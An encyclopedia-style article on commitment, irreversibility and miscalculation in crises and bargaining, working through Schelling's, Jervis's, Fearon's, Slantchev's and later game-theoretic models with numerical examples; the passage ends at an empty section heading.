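# Irreversible commitments in crises and arms races: do they reduce miscalculation?

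## Commitment, irreversibility and miscalculation

In the study of war and bargaining, a commitment is an act that makes a later choice impossible or damaging to avoid. Governments commit themselves when they sign defence treaties, station troops on an ally's soil or announce in public what they would fight for. Commitments differ in their irreversibility, meaning how hard they are to undo once new information arrives. A president can go back on a speech and lose some reputation, but a machine that launches missiles without a human order leaves nobody a chance to reconsider. Since the 1950s some strategists have argued that binding commitments keep the peace because they leave a rival in no doubt about what would follow an attack. Critics answer that the same commitments can produce a war that neither side wanted. The two camps disagree about whether commitments reduce miscalculation, which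 is a choice that leads to conflict because it rests on a false belief about the other side or about events. The debate developed around nuclear weapons and has since extended to competition over advanced AI.

### The game of chicken

The standard model is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver loses face. If neither swerves, both die. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

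| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A thinks B will drive straight with probability *p*. Driving straight then earns A an average of 1 − 11*p*, and swerving earns −*p*, so A does better to drive straight only if *p* is below one in ten. The same is true for B. Each driver's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do, and neither has a firm basis for that expectation. If each drives straight just often enough to make the other indifferent between driving straight and swerving, both drive straight one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred.

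Herman Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war, described a way to win at chicken in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. His "skillful" player gets into the car drunk, puts on dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car has reached high speed. If A does this, B knows that A will drive straight. B would then get −1 by swerving and −10 by driving straight, so B swerves and A gets 1. Giving up the option to swerve helps A because B's only reason to keep going was the hope that A might swerve.

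Kahn attached two conditions, which the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* repeats along with the passage: the other driver must be watching, and must not throw out a wheel at the same time. The table shows what happens when either condition fails. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they are certain to crash. If only A does and B fails to notice, B still drives straight one time in ten and A can no longer swerve, so the risk of a crash rises from one in a hundred to one in ten. A's average payoff stays at −0.1, while B's falls from −0.1 to −1.9. If a crash is worth −1,000, a better stand-in for nuclear war, the unseen commitment raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand.

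### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out the logic of Kahn's trick nine years earlier. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued in general terms that a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" can be a source of power over an opponent.

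Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. If he simply says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him, knowing that he would go higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him with a loss, so $16,000 really is his limit. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

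The trick can fail, as Schelling acknowledged. The seller might find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. Or, if the two sides bargain by letter and each letter binds its writer once signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, locking them into incompatible demands. Schelling thought awareness of this danger would deter people from committing. He also said that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or uncertain.

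Threats of war raise the same problem in a harsher form. A country hardly needs to prove that it would defend its own territory. It is harder to make a threat credible when the country would not want to carry it out, either before or after the event. In 1954, for example, the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, explains that this left a choice between suicide and surrender if the threat failed. A rival who expected Washington to prefer surrender had no reason to believe the threat.

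Schelling argued that the threatener should leave itself "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". If the limits of a threat are vague, both sides know that when the moment comes they will share an interest in finding that nobody has quite crossed them. The commitment leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a legal phrase, called the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. If this works, nobody has to carry out the threat.

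If an irreversible threat fails to deter, it has no further use, and the commitment that made it believable is the only reason left to carry it out. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, but different ways of undoing it favour different sides, and Schelling conceded that they might be unable to cooperate on one.

Ten years later, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that it would not be crazy for the United States to take such a risk, arranging matters so that it had to carry out a ruinous threat, if it could be sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and had control over themselves. These demanding conditions rule out most of the ways in which a crisis might go wrong, and Schelling himself doubted that a responsible government should rest its credibility on a show of automatic response.

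He also described a milder alternative, in which a state builds credibility without staking everything on one decision. This is possible when both the offence and the punishment can be divided into steps. For example, a threat to cut off all foreign aid is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt both sides so much. A threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow.

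### The devices, from words to machines

Political scientists call Schelling's method "tying hands" and distinguish it from "sinking costs," in which a state spends resources up front regardless of what happens later. Some of these devices are much harder to undo than others.

Public pledges are the easiest commitments to reverse. A leader can still back down from one, but incurs an audience cost, the political penalty for making a public threat or promise and not keeping it. Schelling argued that negotiators deliberately seek this penalty when they stir up opinion at home that will permit no concession. Treaties are somewhat more binding, since they put a state's reputation at stake with many governments at once. Schelling saw the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, and the accompanying treaty as a ritual that created an obligation as much as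 it announced one. But commitments made in words still leave loopholes. When the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers interpreted their commitment to the city as a whole leniently and did not knock the wall down.

Tripwire troops are harder to take back. The West Berlin garrison of 12,000 allied soldiers, about 7,000 of them American, could not have held off the Red Army. Schelling wrote that "bluntly, they can die," and in a way that guaranteed that the fighting would not stop there. A government can bring such a force home in quiet times, but hardly under attack. An irreversible act can also bind a party that never agreed to it. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, exploited the difficulty of withdrawal by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the mainland from which evacuation under fire would have been exceedingly difficult. In Schelling's view, this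 committed not only Chiang but also the United States, which might have preferred not to be there.

Brinkmanship, the deliberate raising of a shared risk of war, is hard to place on a scale from reversible to irreversible commitments. A state that moves its forces close to an adversary's creates some chance of a clash that no leader orders. It can remove that risk by pulling the forces back at any time before a clash, but withdrawing them afterward may no longer prevent war.

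A government can commit itself by delegating a decision to someone less likely to hesitate. During the 1964 US presidential campaign, there were proposals to give theatre commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought the aim was partly to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy, or at least to appear to the enemy to do so. A president can revoke such authority in principle, though perhaps not in the few minutes when he would want to. Standing orders can go further by telling soldiers to disregard any later order to stop. A Swiss order given to every soldier in April 1940 declared that the country would fight if attacked and that any order to the contrary, from any source, was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop was false.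 Schelling believed that both orders served mainly discipline and morale. They also make mistakes harder to correct, because a soldier who follows the Swiss order will ignore a forged surrender but also a genuine message that the attack was a mistake.

The most extreme commitment is an automatic device. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that "our rockets will fly automatically" if the West used tanks to hold Berlin, but this was only a verbal threat, possibly made for effect. The pure case is the fictional doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a film on which, Reiter relates, Schelling advised. A computer will destroy humanity if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, and nobody can switch it off. The plot depends on Kahn's condition that the other driver must be watching, because the Soviets have built the machine but have not yet announced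 it.

Reiter argues that, in practice, states avoid tying their hands. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam. Both objections concern how well the theory describes the Cold War. They do not change the payoff table, but they are a good reason not to treat Schelling's anecdotes as evidence that binding oneself works.

### Looking weak and looking threatening

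A deeper objection is that, even if the logic holds, the rival may only be afraid. Schelling mostly wrote about a rival who would advance if he could.

The political scientist Robert Jervis built his work around this possibility. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analysed situations in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. With no world government to protect them, states have to look after themselves, and they may alarm each other by doing so. States with compatible goals can therefore still end up in competition and at war. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) identifies this as one of Jervis's two essential arguments.

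In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two models of how wars start. In the deterrence model, an aggressor doubts the strength or will of the states that defend the existing order, and keeps testing them until somebody fights. In the spiral model, war can start between two states that seek only security. Each arms against the other, takes the other's precautions as proof of hostility, and responds with more of its own. Schelling was expressing the deterrence model when he remarked that Washington could not let the communist powers "learn by experience" that they could seize territory without a genuine risk of war.

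The two models have opposite implications for a binding commitment to fight. If the rival is an aggressor, the commitment removes a dangerous doubt about whether the state will fight. If the rival is acting out of fear, the commitment may confirm that fear, and the state that made it cannot withdraw it after discovering the mistake. Which model applies depends on what the rival wants, which the government making the commitment usually does not know.

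Some commitments do not feed a spiral. Jervis argued that the security dilemma weakens when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Some of the commitments Schelling described meet the second condition. The twelve thousand Western troops in West Berlin, surrounded by East Germany, were poorly suited to an invasion, so they could bind the West to fight without adding much to Soviet fears of attack. Moving a large armoured force to a border also binds a state, but to the other side it looks like preparation for an offensive.

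### Four errors

"Miscalculation" covers false beliefs about several things, and commitments do not affect them all in the same way. This reference therefore separates four errors. The division is its own, not Schelling's or Jervis's.

A state may be wrong about its rival's resolve, meaning the rival's willingness to fight rather than concede. In January 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) described President Bush as trying to convince Saddam Hussein that the American commitment to drive Iraq out of Kuwait was absolute and irrevocable. Bush was trying to prevent Iraq from mistakenly believing that he would back down. Schelling's theory addresses this kind of error, and the case for commitment is strongest here because a rival that sees a state give up its option to retreat no longer has a reason to expect it to retreat.

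Making a commitment irreversible may not correct errors about intentions. When the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops in Lebanon in 1958, Schelling thought the move would discourage Soviet intervention in Lebanon, Jordan or Iraq. A planner in Moscow who took the same troops for the vanguard of an invasion of Iraq would have misread their purpose. Making the deployment harder to reverse would not have corrected him and might well have made him surer. Formal models of fear, in which each side's suspicion gives the other a reason to strike first, start from this kind of error.

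An opponent may also be wrong about whether a commitment exists or what would trigger it. According to Schelling, nobody in May 1950 could have confidently guessed whether the United States would fight for South Korea. In a speech, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had described a defence perimeter that excluded South Korea, but had also pointed to United Nations obligations that might cover it. Whoever decided to invade that June guessed wrong, although Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced them. A clear, public commitment would have reduced the danger of such a mistake. Secret or ambiguous commitments create this danger because the opponent may not recognise them, just as a driver in a game of chicken may not swerve if he didn't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel.

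Finally, a state can be wrong about whether the triggering event has happened. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling judged that the statement made it somewhat more likely that a single atomic explosion in the hemisphere would set off general nuclear war. If Washington had mistaken an accidental explosion for a missile from Cuba, the pledge would have pushed it towards war over an attack that had not happened. Discretion protects against this error, but Schelling advised the threatener to give it up. He also argued that a threat must attach to visible acts to be enforceable, which may mean punishing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. This adds to the risk, because such a trigger, though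 easier to observe, will sometimes punish people who would never have used their weapons.

Whether irreversible commitments reduce miscalculation therefore depends on which error is meant. A government also cannot choose only the effects it wants. Publicity that makes a commitment clear may also make it alarming, and an automatic response that convinces a rival of the government's resolve will also be triggered by a false alarm. An irreversible commitment can make an opponent who sees it back down, but it also prevents the government from changing course to avoid an unexpected danger. The overall effect can be to reduce or increase miscalculation, depending on which false beliefs are most likely in a particular crisis and how long the parties have to correct them.

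## Signalling models: what one side's commitment tells the other

A binding commitment seems best suited to correcting one of the four errors, a false belief about a rival's resolve. But governments can talk to each other, so it isn't obvious why they should need such a drastic step. The political scientist James Fearon examined this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and in two other papers of the 1990s he modelled what a rival can learn from a costly signal that it can't learn from words alone.

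### Why rivals cannot simply ask

War is costly, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If their chances of winning are equal, each values war at $30 (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any split that gives each more than that. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that two fully rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement between such governments must come from something that one knows and the other doesn't, such as a military secret.

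Governments can also agree on the odds and still fight, because one may not know how much a war would hurt the other. In Fearon's model of this, state A takes as much of the prize as it likes, and B either accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose the odds are even and war would cost A $20, as before. If war would cost B $20 too, B will accept being left with $30, so A can safely take $70. If war would cost B $40, B will accept $10, so A can take $90. If A thinks the higher cost is three times as likely as the lower one, taking $90 earns it an average of $75, compared with a certain $70, so A takes $90 and accepts a one-in-four chance of war.

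If war comes, A has misjudged B's resolve, which counts as miscalculation even though A made the best bet it could. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he described are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

B could prevent this war by convincing A that B's own costs are low. But B would have reason to send the same message if its costs were high, because A would leave it $30 instead of $10 if A believed it. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the message. Fearon asked why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Asking would have helped only if the Germans could have believed the answers.

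Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it. A rising power, for example, may be unable to convince a declining one that it won't exploit its future strength, so the declining power may attack while it still can. Better information about resolve doesn't solve this problem, but a binding limit on what the rising power can do might.

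### A cost that a bluffer will not pay

To be believed, a state has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing. *National Security Strategy* (2014), a set of lecture notes by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, gives an example. A challenger can escalate a dispute. The defender then gives way or resists, and a challenger who meets resistance either backs down or fights. Each side gets 10 if the other gives way and −10 if it gives way itself, and both get 0 if the challenger doesn't escalate. If the defender resists, a weak challenger backs down because he would lose 12 in a war, while a tough one fights because he would lose only 1. The defender would lose 15 in a war with a tough challenger, so she wants to resist only a weak one, but she can't tell which she is facing.

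Suppose the defender thinks there is a 40% chance that the challenger is tough. If escalating doesn't reduce the challenger's payoff, weak challengers sometimes bluff, and the defender resists half the time so that they gain nothing on average by bluffing. The risk of war is then 20%. If escalating instead reduces a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11, even a successful bluff would leave a weak challenger with −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Only tough challengers then escalate, the defender gives way to them, and there is no war.

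If the cost to the weak challenger falls to 7, a successful bluff gains him 3, and weak challengers sometimes bluff again. But the gain is so small that the defender needs to resist only 15% of the time to limit bluffing, and the risk of war is 6%. Slantchev assumes that escalation costs the weak challenger more than the tough one. If it cost both of them 5, weak challengers would still bluff, but the risk of war would be 10%, half the risk when escalation cost nothing.

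All these costs are sunk, so they tell the defender something about the challenger without changing what he will do if she resists.

### Audience costs and the point of no return

Audience costs change what a leader will do. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a public crisis between two leaders who do not know each other's willingness to fight. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down gives up the prize and suffers an audience cost, which grows as the crisis goes on.

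Suppose a leader would lose 40 units by going to war, and would lose 10 by backing down after one day, 20 after two and so on. For the first three days he would rather back down than fight. By the fifth he would rather fight, though neither the prize nor the balance of forces has changed. A leader who would lose only 15 in a war reaches that point on the second day.

The confrontation is informative because the penalty for backing down rises over time. A leader who means to back down does best to do it early, and stays in only because he hopes the other side will quit first. Each day that he stays therefore makes it more likely that he will fight. In equilibrium, meaning that neither leader could do better by changing strategy alone, both learn whether the other would still prefer to settle. But the same penalty that drives out bluffers also makes leaders who would have settled on the first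 day choose to fight on the fifth. Models of two-sided commitment address what happens when both leaders reach that point.

Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. The balance of military power has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because both sides could see it beforehand and took it into account when deciding whether to enter. He suggested that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies, and that this might ease the security dilemma between democracies. Researchers have since tested for audience costs in historical data. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates them using a game based on Fearon's, and allows for a country accepting a large audience cost today if it expects the resulting peace to last. The point of no return may therefore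 come later than it would if the crisis were considered in isolation.

### Tying hands or sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares sunk-cost and audience-cost signals in two versions of the same game. A state first chooses whether to send a costly signal of its interest in an issue. A rival sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If the rival challenges, the state either fights or gives way.

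Fearon found that in equilibrium leaders never send either kind of signal and then fail to respond to a challenge. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war, as judged before anyone knows which leaders are resolved.

The following figures, which are illustrative and not Fearon's own, show how leaders can gain from the method that produces more wars. Half of all defenders are resolved, because they value their territory at 100 and would gain 5 by fighting for it. The other half are unresolved, because they value their territory at only 50 and would lose 20 by fighting. Any defender who gives way gets 0. Four in five challengers are cautious, and would gain 50 if the defender gave way but lose 40 in a war. One in five is eager, and would rather fight than stay out.

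If defenders can send no signal, a cautious challenger is equally likely to face a resolved defender, who will fight, or an unresolved one, who will give way and let him gain without fighting. Challenging is worth 5 to him on average, so he challenges, and the risk of war is 50%.

If defenders can spend money up front, a resolved defender spends 40. An unresolved defender gains nothing by doing the same, because keeping cautious challengers away would be worth only 40 (four-fifths of 50). Cautious challengers don't challenge defenders who spend, and war breaks out only when an eager challenger meets a resolved defender, which happens 10% of the time.

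In the final case, defenders can make a public pledge that adds an audience cost of 30 for giving way. An unresolved defender who has pledged would lose 30 by giving way and 20 by fighting, so he fights. Every defender pledges and every cautious challenger stays away. Eager challengers still attack, but now all defenders fight them, and the risk of war is 20%.

| | Risk of war | Average payoff, resolved defender | Average payoff, unresolved defender |
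|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Sunk cost of 40 | 10% | 41 | 0 |
| Public pledge | 20% | 81 | 36 |

Defenders do better by pledging than by spending because they lose nothing if the pledge deters the challenger, and even those who could not gain by spending can gain by pledging. But pledging leads to more wars than spending does, because defenders who lack resolve, and would otherwise have given way to an eager challenger, fight once they have pledged.

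Whether pledges lead to more war than silence depends on how many defenders would have fought anyway. If only one defender in ten is resolved, the risk of war is 10% with no signal and 2% with sunk costs, but still 20% with pledges. None of the additional wars comes from misreading a pledge, since eager challengers attack knowing that war will follow. A commitment can therefore remove miscalculation about resolve and still make war more likely.

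In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, so any signal should be convincing. But he noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in all real cases.

### When the rival doubts the pledge

In the example above, every challenger knows that a pledge binds the defender who made it. Suppose instead that a cautious challenger is unsure, and puts the chance that the pledge is binding at *b*. Challenging then earns him 50(1 − *b*) − 40*b*, or 50 − 90*b*, on average. Staying out earns him 0, so he challenges whenever *b* is below 5/9, or about 56%.

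Suppose an unresolved defender has made a pledge and the challenger puts *b* at 0.4. The challenger expects to gain 14 by challenging, so he does so despite the pledge. The defender would have given way without the pledge, but giving way now costs him 30 and war costs him 20, so he fights and the challenger loses 40.

If only four in ten such pledges bind the leaders who make them, the challenger's estimate of 0.4 was right and he was unlucky. Making the pledge more binding would not have helped unless he had noticed the change. Had the audience cost been 300 instead of 30 without his noticing, his estimate would have been the same and the defender would still have fought. An audience cost of 10 would have let the defender back out, so it would not have deterred a challenger who understood it.

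Defenders may still want to take the gamble. For example, an unresolved defender might keep territory worth 50 if challengers believe his pledge and lose 20 if they don't. He gains on average from pledging if the chance that they believe him is above two in seven, so he might pledge even if seven in ten cautious challengers would disbelieve him and start a war. Whether a leader expects to gain from a commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether it keeps the peace.

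In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both kinds of signal affected judgements of resolve (*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*). This is some evidence that decision-makers respond to these signals, but it does not show how often they misread them, or whether they would correctly judge the chance of a binding commitment to be above or below 5/9.

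### Mobilisation as a signal and a trap

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that the division between sinking costs and tying hands does not fit the most common military signals. A government that mobilises pays at once, whatever happens later. It also improves its chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive compared with giving way. Fearon had acknowledged in a footnote that spending on arms should raise the chance of victory, but did not include this in his analysis.

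In Slantchev's model, the holder of a territory first decides how many forces to mobilise. A rival, who alone knows how much she values the territory, either accepts the situation or mobilises her own forces. If she mobilises, the holder can give way, attack or stand firm. If he stands firm, she either gives way or attacks. Each side bears the expense of any forces it mobilises, whatever the outcome, and war brings both further losses. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on its share of the total forces, adjusted for any advantage in attacking or defending.

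A simple example, which is not Slantchev's and leaves out the adjustment for attack and defence, shows how the holder can get into trouble. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to him and war would cost each side 10. He mobilises 20, which is enough to deter any rival who values the territory at less than about 58. But this rival also values it at 100, and her best reply is to mobilise about 25, which gives her a 56% chance of winning and him 44%. From this point, fighting is worth about 34 to him and giving way is worth nothing, so he won't give way, and neither will she. To make him yield, she would have had to mobilise more than 180, which is more than the territory is worth to her.

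He could have deterred her by mobilising 47. If he had mobilised only 2, she would have needed little more than 18 to make him give way. But he mobilised 20, which was too much for him to back down and not enough to deter her. In a draft of the article, Slantchev (2004) called this "painting oneself into a corner". The figures also reproduce one of Slantchev's odder results, that peace may require more arms than war. Deterring this rival would have taken 47, while the two sides went to war with about 45 between them.

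The risk of war first rises and then falls as the rival's interest in the territory grows. In the draft, Slantchev showed that a rival who cares little about it may stay out, while one who cares a moderate amount mobilises and attacks with certainty. A rival who cares a great deal mobilises so heavily that the holder gives up. In the example, a rival who valued the territory at 600 would willingly mobilise the 180 or so needed to make the holder give up.

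Slantchev found that bluffing is possible when a signal both sinks costs and ties hands, whereas Fearon had found no bluffing when a signal does only one of these. Slantchev also argued that, because purely military moves can create believable commitments, democracies may have less of a signalling advantage than the work on audience costs suggests. More important for miscalculation, the two sides in his model can fight even with complete information. The holder misjudged, at the start, how much force would deter this rival. By the time fighting begins he may know exactly what she wants, but better communication would not stop the war, because each side now prefers fighting to giving way.

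*Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation, compares two signals, mobilising and tying one's hands with a pledge. It finds that mobilising can be the better choice because it also prepares the state to fight if deterrence fails, whereas a state that only made a pledge has to fight with the forces it already had. The advantage of mobilising grows if the state is pessimistic about deterrence or averse to risk, and if the spending would add a lot to its strength.

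### Threats made in private

A public threat also reaches the rival's voters, who may punish their leader for giving in to it. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) modelled a crisis in which both leaders have a domestic audience. He found that a private threat, which the rival leader hears but the public does not, can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, even though it is less believable.

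The unresolved defender from the earlier example shows why this might be so. Suppose the other side threatens him in public, and he would lose 30 with his voters by giving in. He would lose only 20 in a war, so he fights even if he is certain the threat is real. If the same threat reaches him through an ambassador, he loses nothing by giving in. He would gain 50 by resisting a bluff and lose 20 by resisting a real threat, so he gives in once he thinks the threat is more than about 71% likely to be real. A private threat that he partly doubts can therefore succeed when a public threat would lead to war even if he fully believed it. Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada, which the two governments settled in 1903.

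Private diplomacy leaves both leaders room to retreat, which reduces the danger of lock-in. But as Fearon pointed out, a leader who loses nothing by bluffing has no reason not to bluff. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* nevertheless describes a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia privately, in noncommittal terms and without any explicit cost. Most theories of signalling imply that Russia should have learned nothing from this. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* points to economic models in which costless statements about several issues can convey information even when statements about a single issue could not. A government has less reason to lie when it says which of two demands matters more to it than when it says only that it cares a great deal.

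Records from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 give this argument some support. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents to find what shaped the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Soviet public statements were noisier than private ones and had less effect on those assessments. Actions had more effect than either. This evidence covers how one government read one adversary during a confrontation that lasted for years. A government facing an unfamiliar rival in a crisis of a few days might have much more trouble telling a private warning from a bluff.

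## Bargaining models: when both sides commit

A commitment helps the side that makes it when the rival sees it in time and can still give way. But in most disputes the rival also wants to commit. Each government can promise its public that it won't yield, and neither has to wait for the other. Economists have studied this problem with a simple game in which two negotiators must agree on how to divide a prize worth 1 or lose it.

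### Not knowing how hard it will be to back down

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) turned Schelling's argument into a formal model. Two negotiators announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. If not, each privately learns how much he would lose by withdrawing, then either sticks to his demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing. When they choose their demands, they know only the odds that withdrawing will mean a large loss.

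Leaders often face this kind of uncertainty. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives the example of the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government, who made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill before either knew which way public opinion would swing. It swung heavily toward Hazare, so he had far more to lose by retreating than the government did, and the government backed down.

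Dutta simplifies Crawford's model so that withdrawing a demand costs either nothing or more than the whole prize. Suppose each side has a 40% chance of facing the high cost, in which case it won't withdraw. If both ask for 0.5 of the prize, each gets that for certain. But suppose A asks for 0.75 while B still asks for 0.5. If both can withdraw at no cost, both do. Each then gets what the other had offered it, and they split the rest equally.

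| | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is stuck | 24% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only B is stuck | 24% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither is stuck | 36% | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Both are stuck | 16% | 0 | 0 |

A averages 0.525, slightly more than the 0.5 he would be sure to get from an even split, so he has a reason to abandon it. B can reason in the same way. If both ask for 0.7, neither can gain by changing his demand alone, but they lose the prize 16% of the time and each averages 0.42.

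In an early draft, Dutta proves that every equilibrium of this simplified game carries some risk of deadlock if the chance of getting stuck is below one half. Each side is then tempted to make a commitment because its rival's probably won't bind. When the chance is high, Crawford found that peaceful equilibria typically exist, since a greedy demand is likely to run into a rival who can't withdraw. But Dutta's version always has another equilibrium, in which both sides ask for too much and lose the prize whenever both get stuck. If each has a 90% chance of getting stuck, they lose it 81% of the time.

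### Why both sides demand everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker conclusion. In their model, negotiators can attempt a commitment, which slightly lowers their payoff and succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is below 1 and the negotiators repeatedly rule out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, only one outcome remains, in which conflict occurs with probability *q*².

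In the simplest case, two uncommitted negotiators would split the prize evenly. Neither would then give up anything to commit to half or less, because he can expect to do at least as well by staying flexible. He would make that sacrifice only to commit to a demand for more than half, and any two such demands add up to more than the whole prize.

Since the two sides' demands will clash anyway, a negotiator gains nothing by asking for less. Demanding 0.6 of the prize leads to deadlock with a committed rival just as surely as demanding all of it, and it earns less against a rival whose attempt to commit has failed. A negotiator who tries to commit will therefore demand everything.

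A negotiator must still decide whether to attempt a commitment. Against a rival who stays flexible, trying is clearly better as long as the cost is small. Against a rival who tries to commit to taking everything, a flexible negotiator gets half if the rival's attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds. If he also makes an attempt, he gets half when both fail and the whole prize when his succeeds and the rival's fails. The table gives his average share against such a rival, before subtracting the cost of the attempt.

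| Chance that an attempt succeeds | If he stays flexible | If he tries to commit too | Risk of conflict if both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 81% |

Both negotiators try to commit, and both end up worse off than if neither could, in which case each would have received half. Each is right about what the other is attempting and about the odds. The only thing they don't know is whether the other's attempt will succeed, and they find out too late to use the information.

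If attempts to commit never fail, the last step of the argument no longer holds. Against a rival who is certain to be committed to taking everything, a negotiator does better to give in and save the cost of committing. The ability to commit therefore doesn't settle who yields when both sides have it, and the negotiators are back in a game of chicken, now over who commits first. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three surviving outcomes. In two of them one side takes the whole prize, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If flexible negotiators would split the prize evenly and the commitment cost is 0.01, each side in the third outcome commits 98% of the time, and they fight about 96% of the time.

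In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that the two sides in such a game cannot reach an efficient compromise, even if they can pay each other. They saw only one alternative to costly conflict, a very unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other. Rival great powers have seldom been willing to accept such a relationship.

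### How much depends on the device

A high chance that commitments will hold makes a peaceful split possible in Crawford's model, but in Ellingsen and Miettinen's it makes conflict more likely unless commitment is certain. The difference arises partly because a negotiator in Crawford's model who asks for half may become committed to that demand, which deters a rival from asking for more. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, nobody sacrifices anything to commit to a half that he expects to get anyway.

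Dutta also objected that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a failed attempt at commitment forces a negotiator to give way, whatever the other does. But a leader who could retreat with little penalty doesn't have to, and he will stand firm if he sees that his rival is about to retreat.

He therefore made the decision to back down depend on its cost, and allowed that cost to take any value from zero to more than the whole prize. A larger demand then makes the other side more likely to stick to its own commitment. If A insists on 0.9 of the prize, B gets only 0.1 by conceding, so B will hold out if backing down would cost him more than 0.1. If A asks for 0.6, B will concede at any cost up to 0.4.

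Dutta found that deadlock can't occur in equilibrium if both sides face the same cost of backing down and each learns it almost exactly before deciding whether to stick to its commitment. The same is true if their costs are independent, provided that high costs are likely enough. The result depends on costs that vary by degrees. If the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, deadlock becomes possible again, even when both sides know they will face the same cost.

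Audience costs probably vary by degrees, since voters forgive some retreats more readily than others, so Dutta's model is a reasonable guide to public pledges. An automatic device is closer to all or nothing, so Ellingsen and Miettinen's result is the more relevant warning. Neither model fits a device if its owner doesn't know how often it fails.

Having time to bargain again also helps. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2024), two sides that both refuse to concede go on to another round of demands, and the main loss is delay. Dutta found that "familiar" bargainers, meaning those who won't follow a plan that both would want to renegotiate, agree at once. The assumption that there will be another round suits a wage dispute better than a nuclear crisis, which may not allow one.

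Efficient agreement is harder with more parties if all of them must agree. According to *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining* (2020), the temptation to commit prevents efficient agreements under unanimity when the number of players is large enough, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. Crises are closer to the unanimity case, because governments can't outvote one that insists on fighting.

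These results are theorems, so they hold for players who reason as the models assume. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies how people bargain in the laboratory when they can commit.

### Public promises and war

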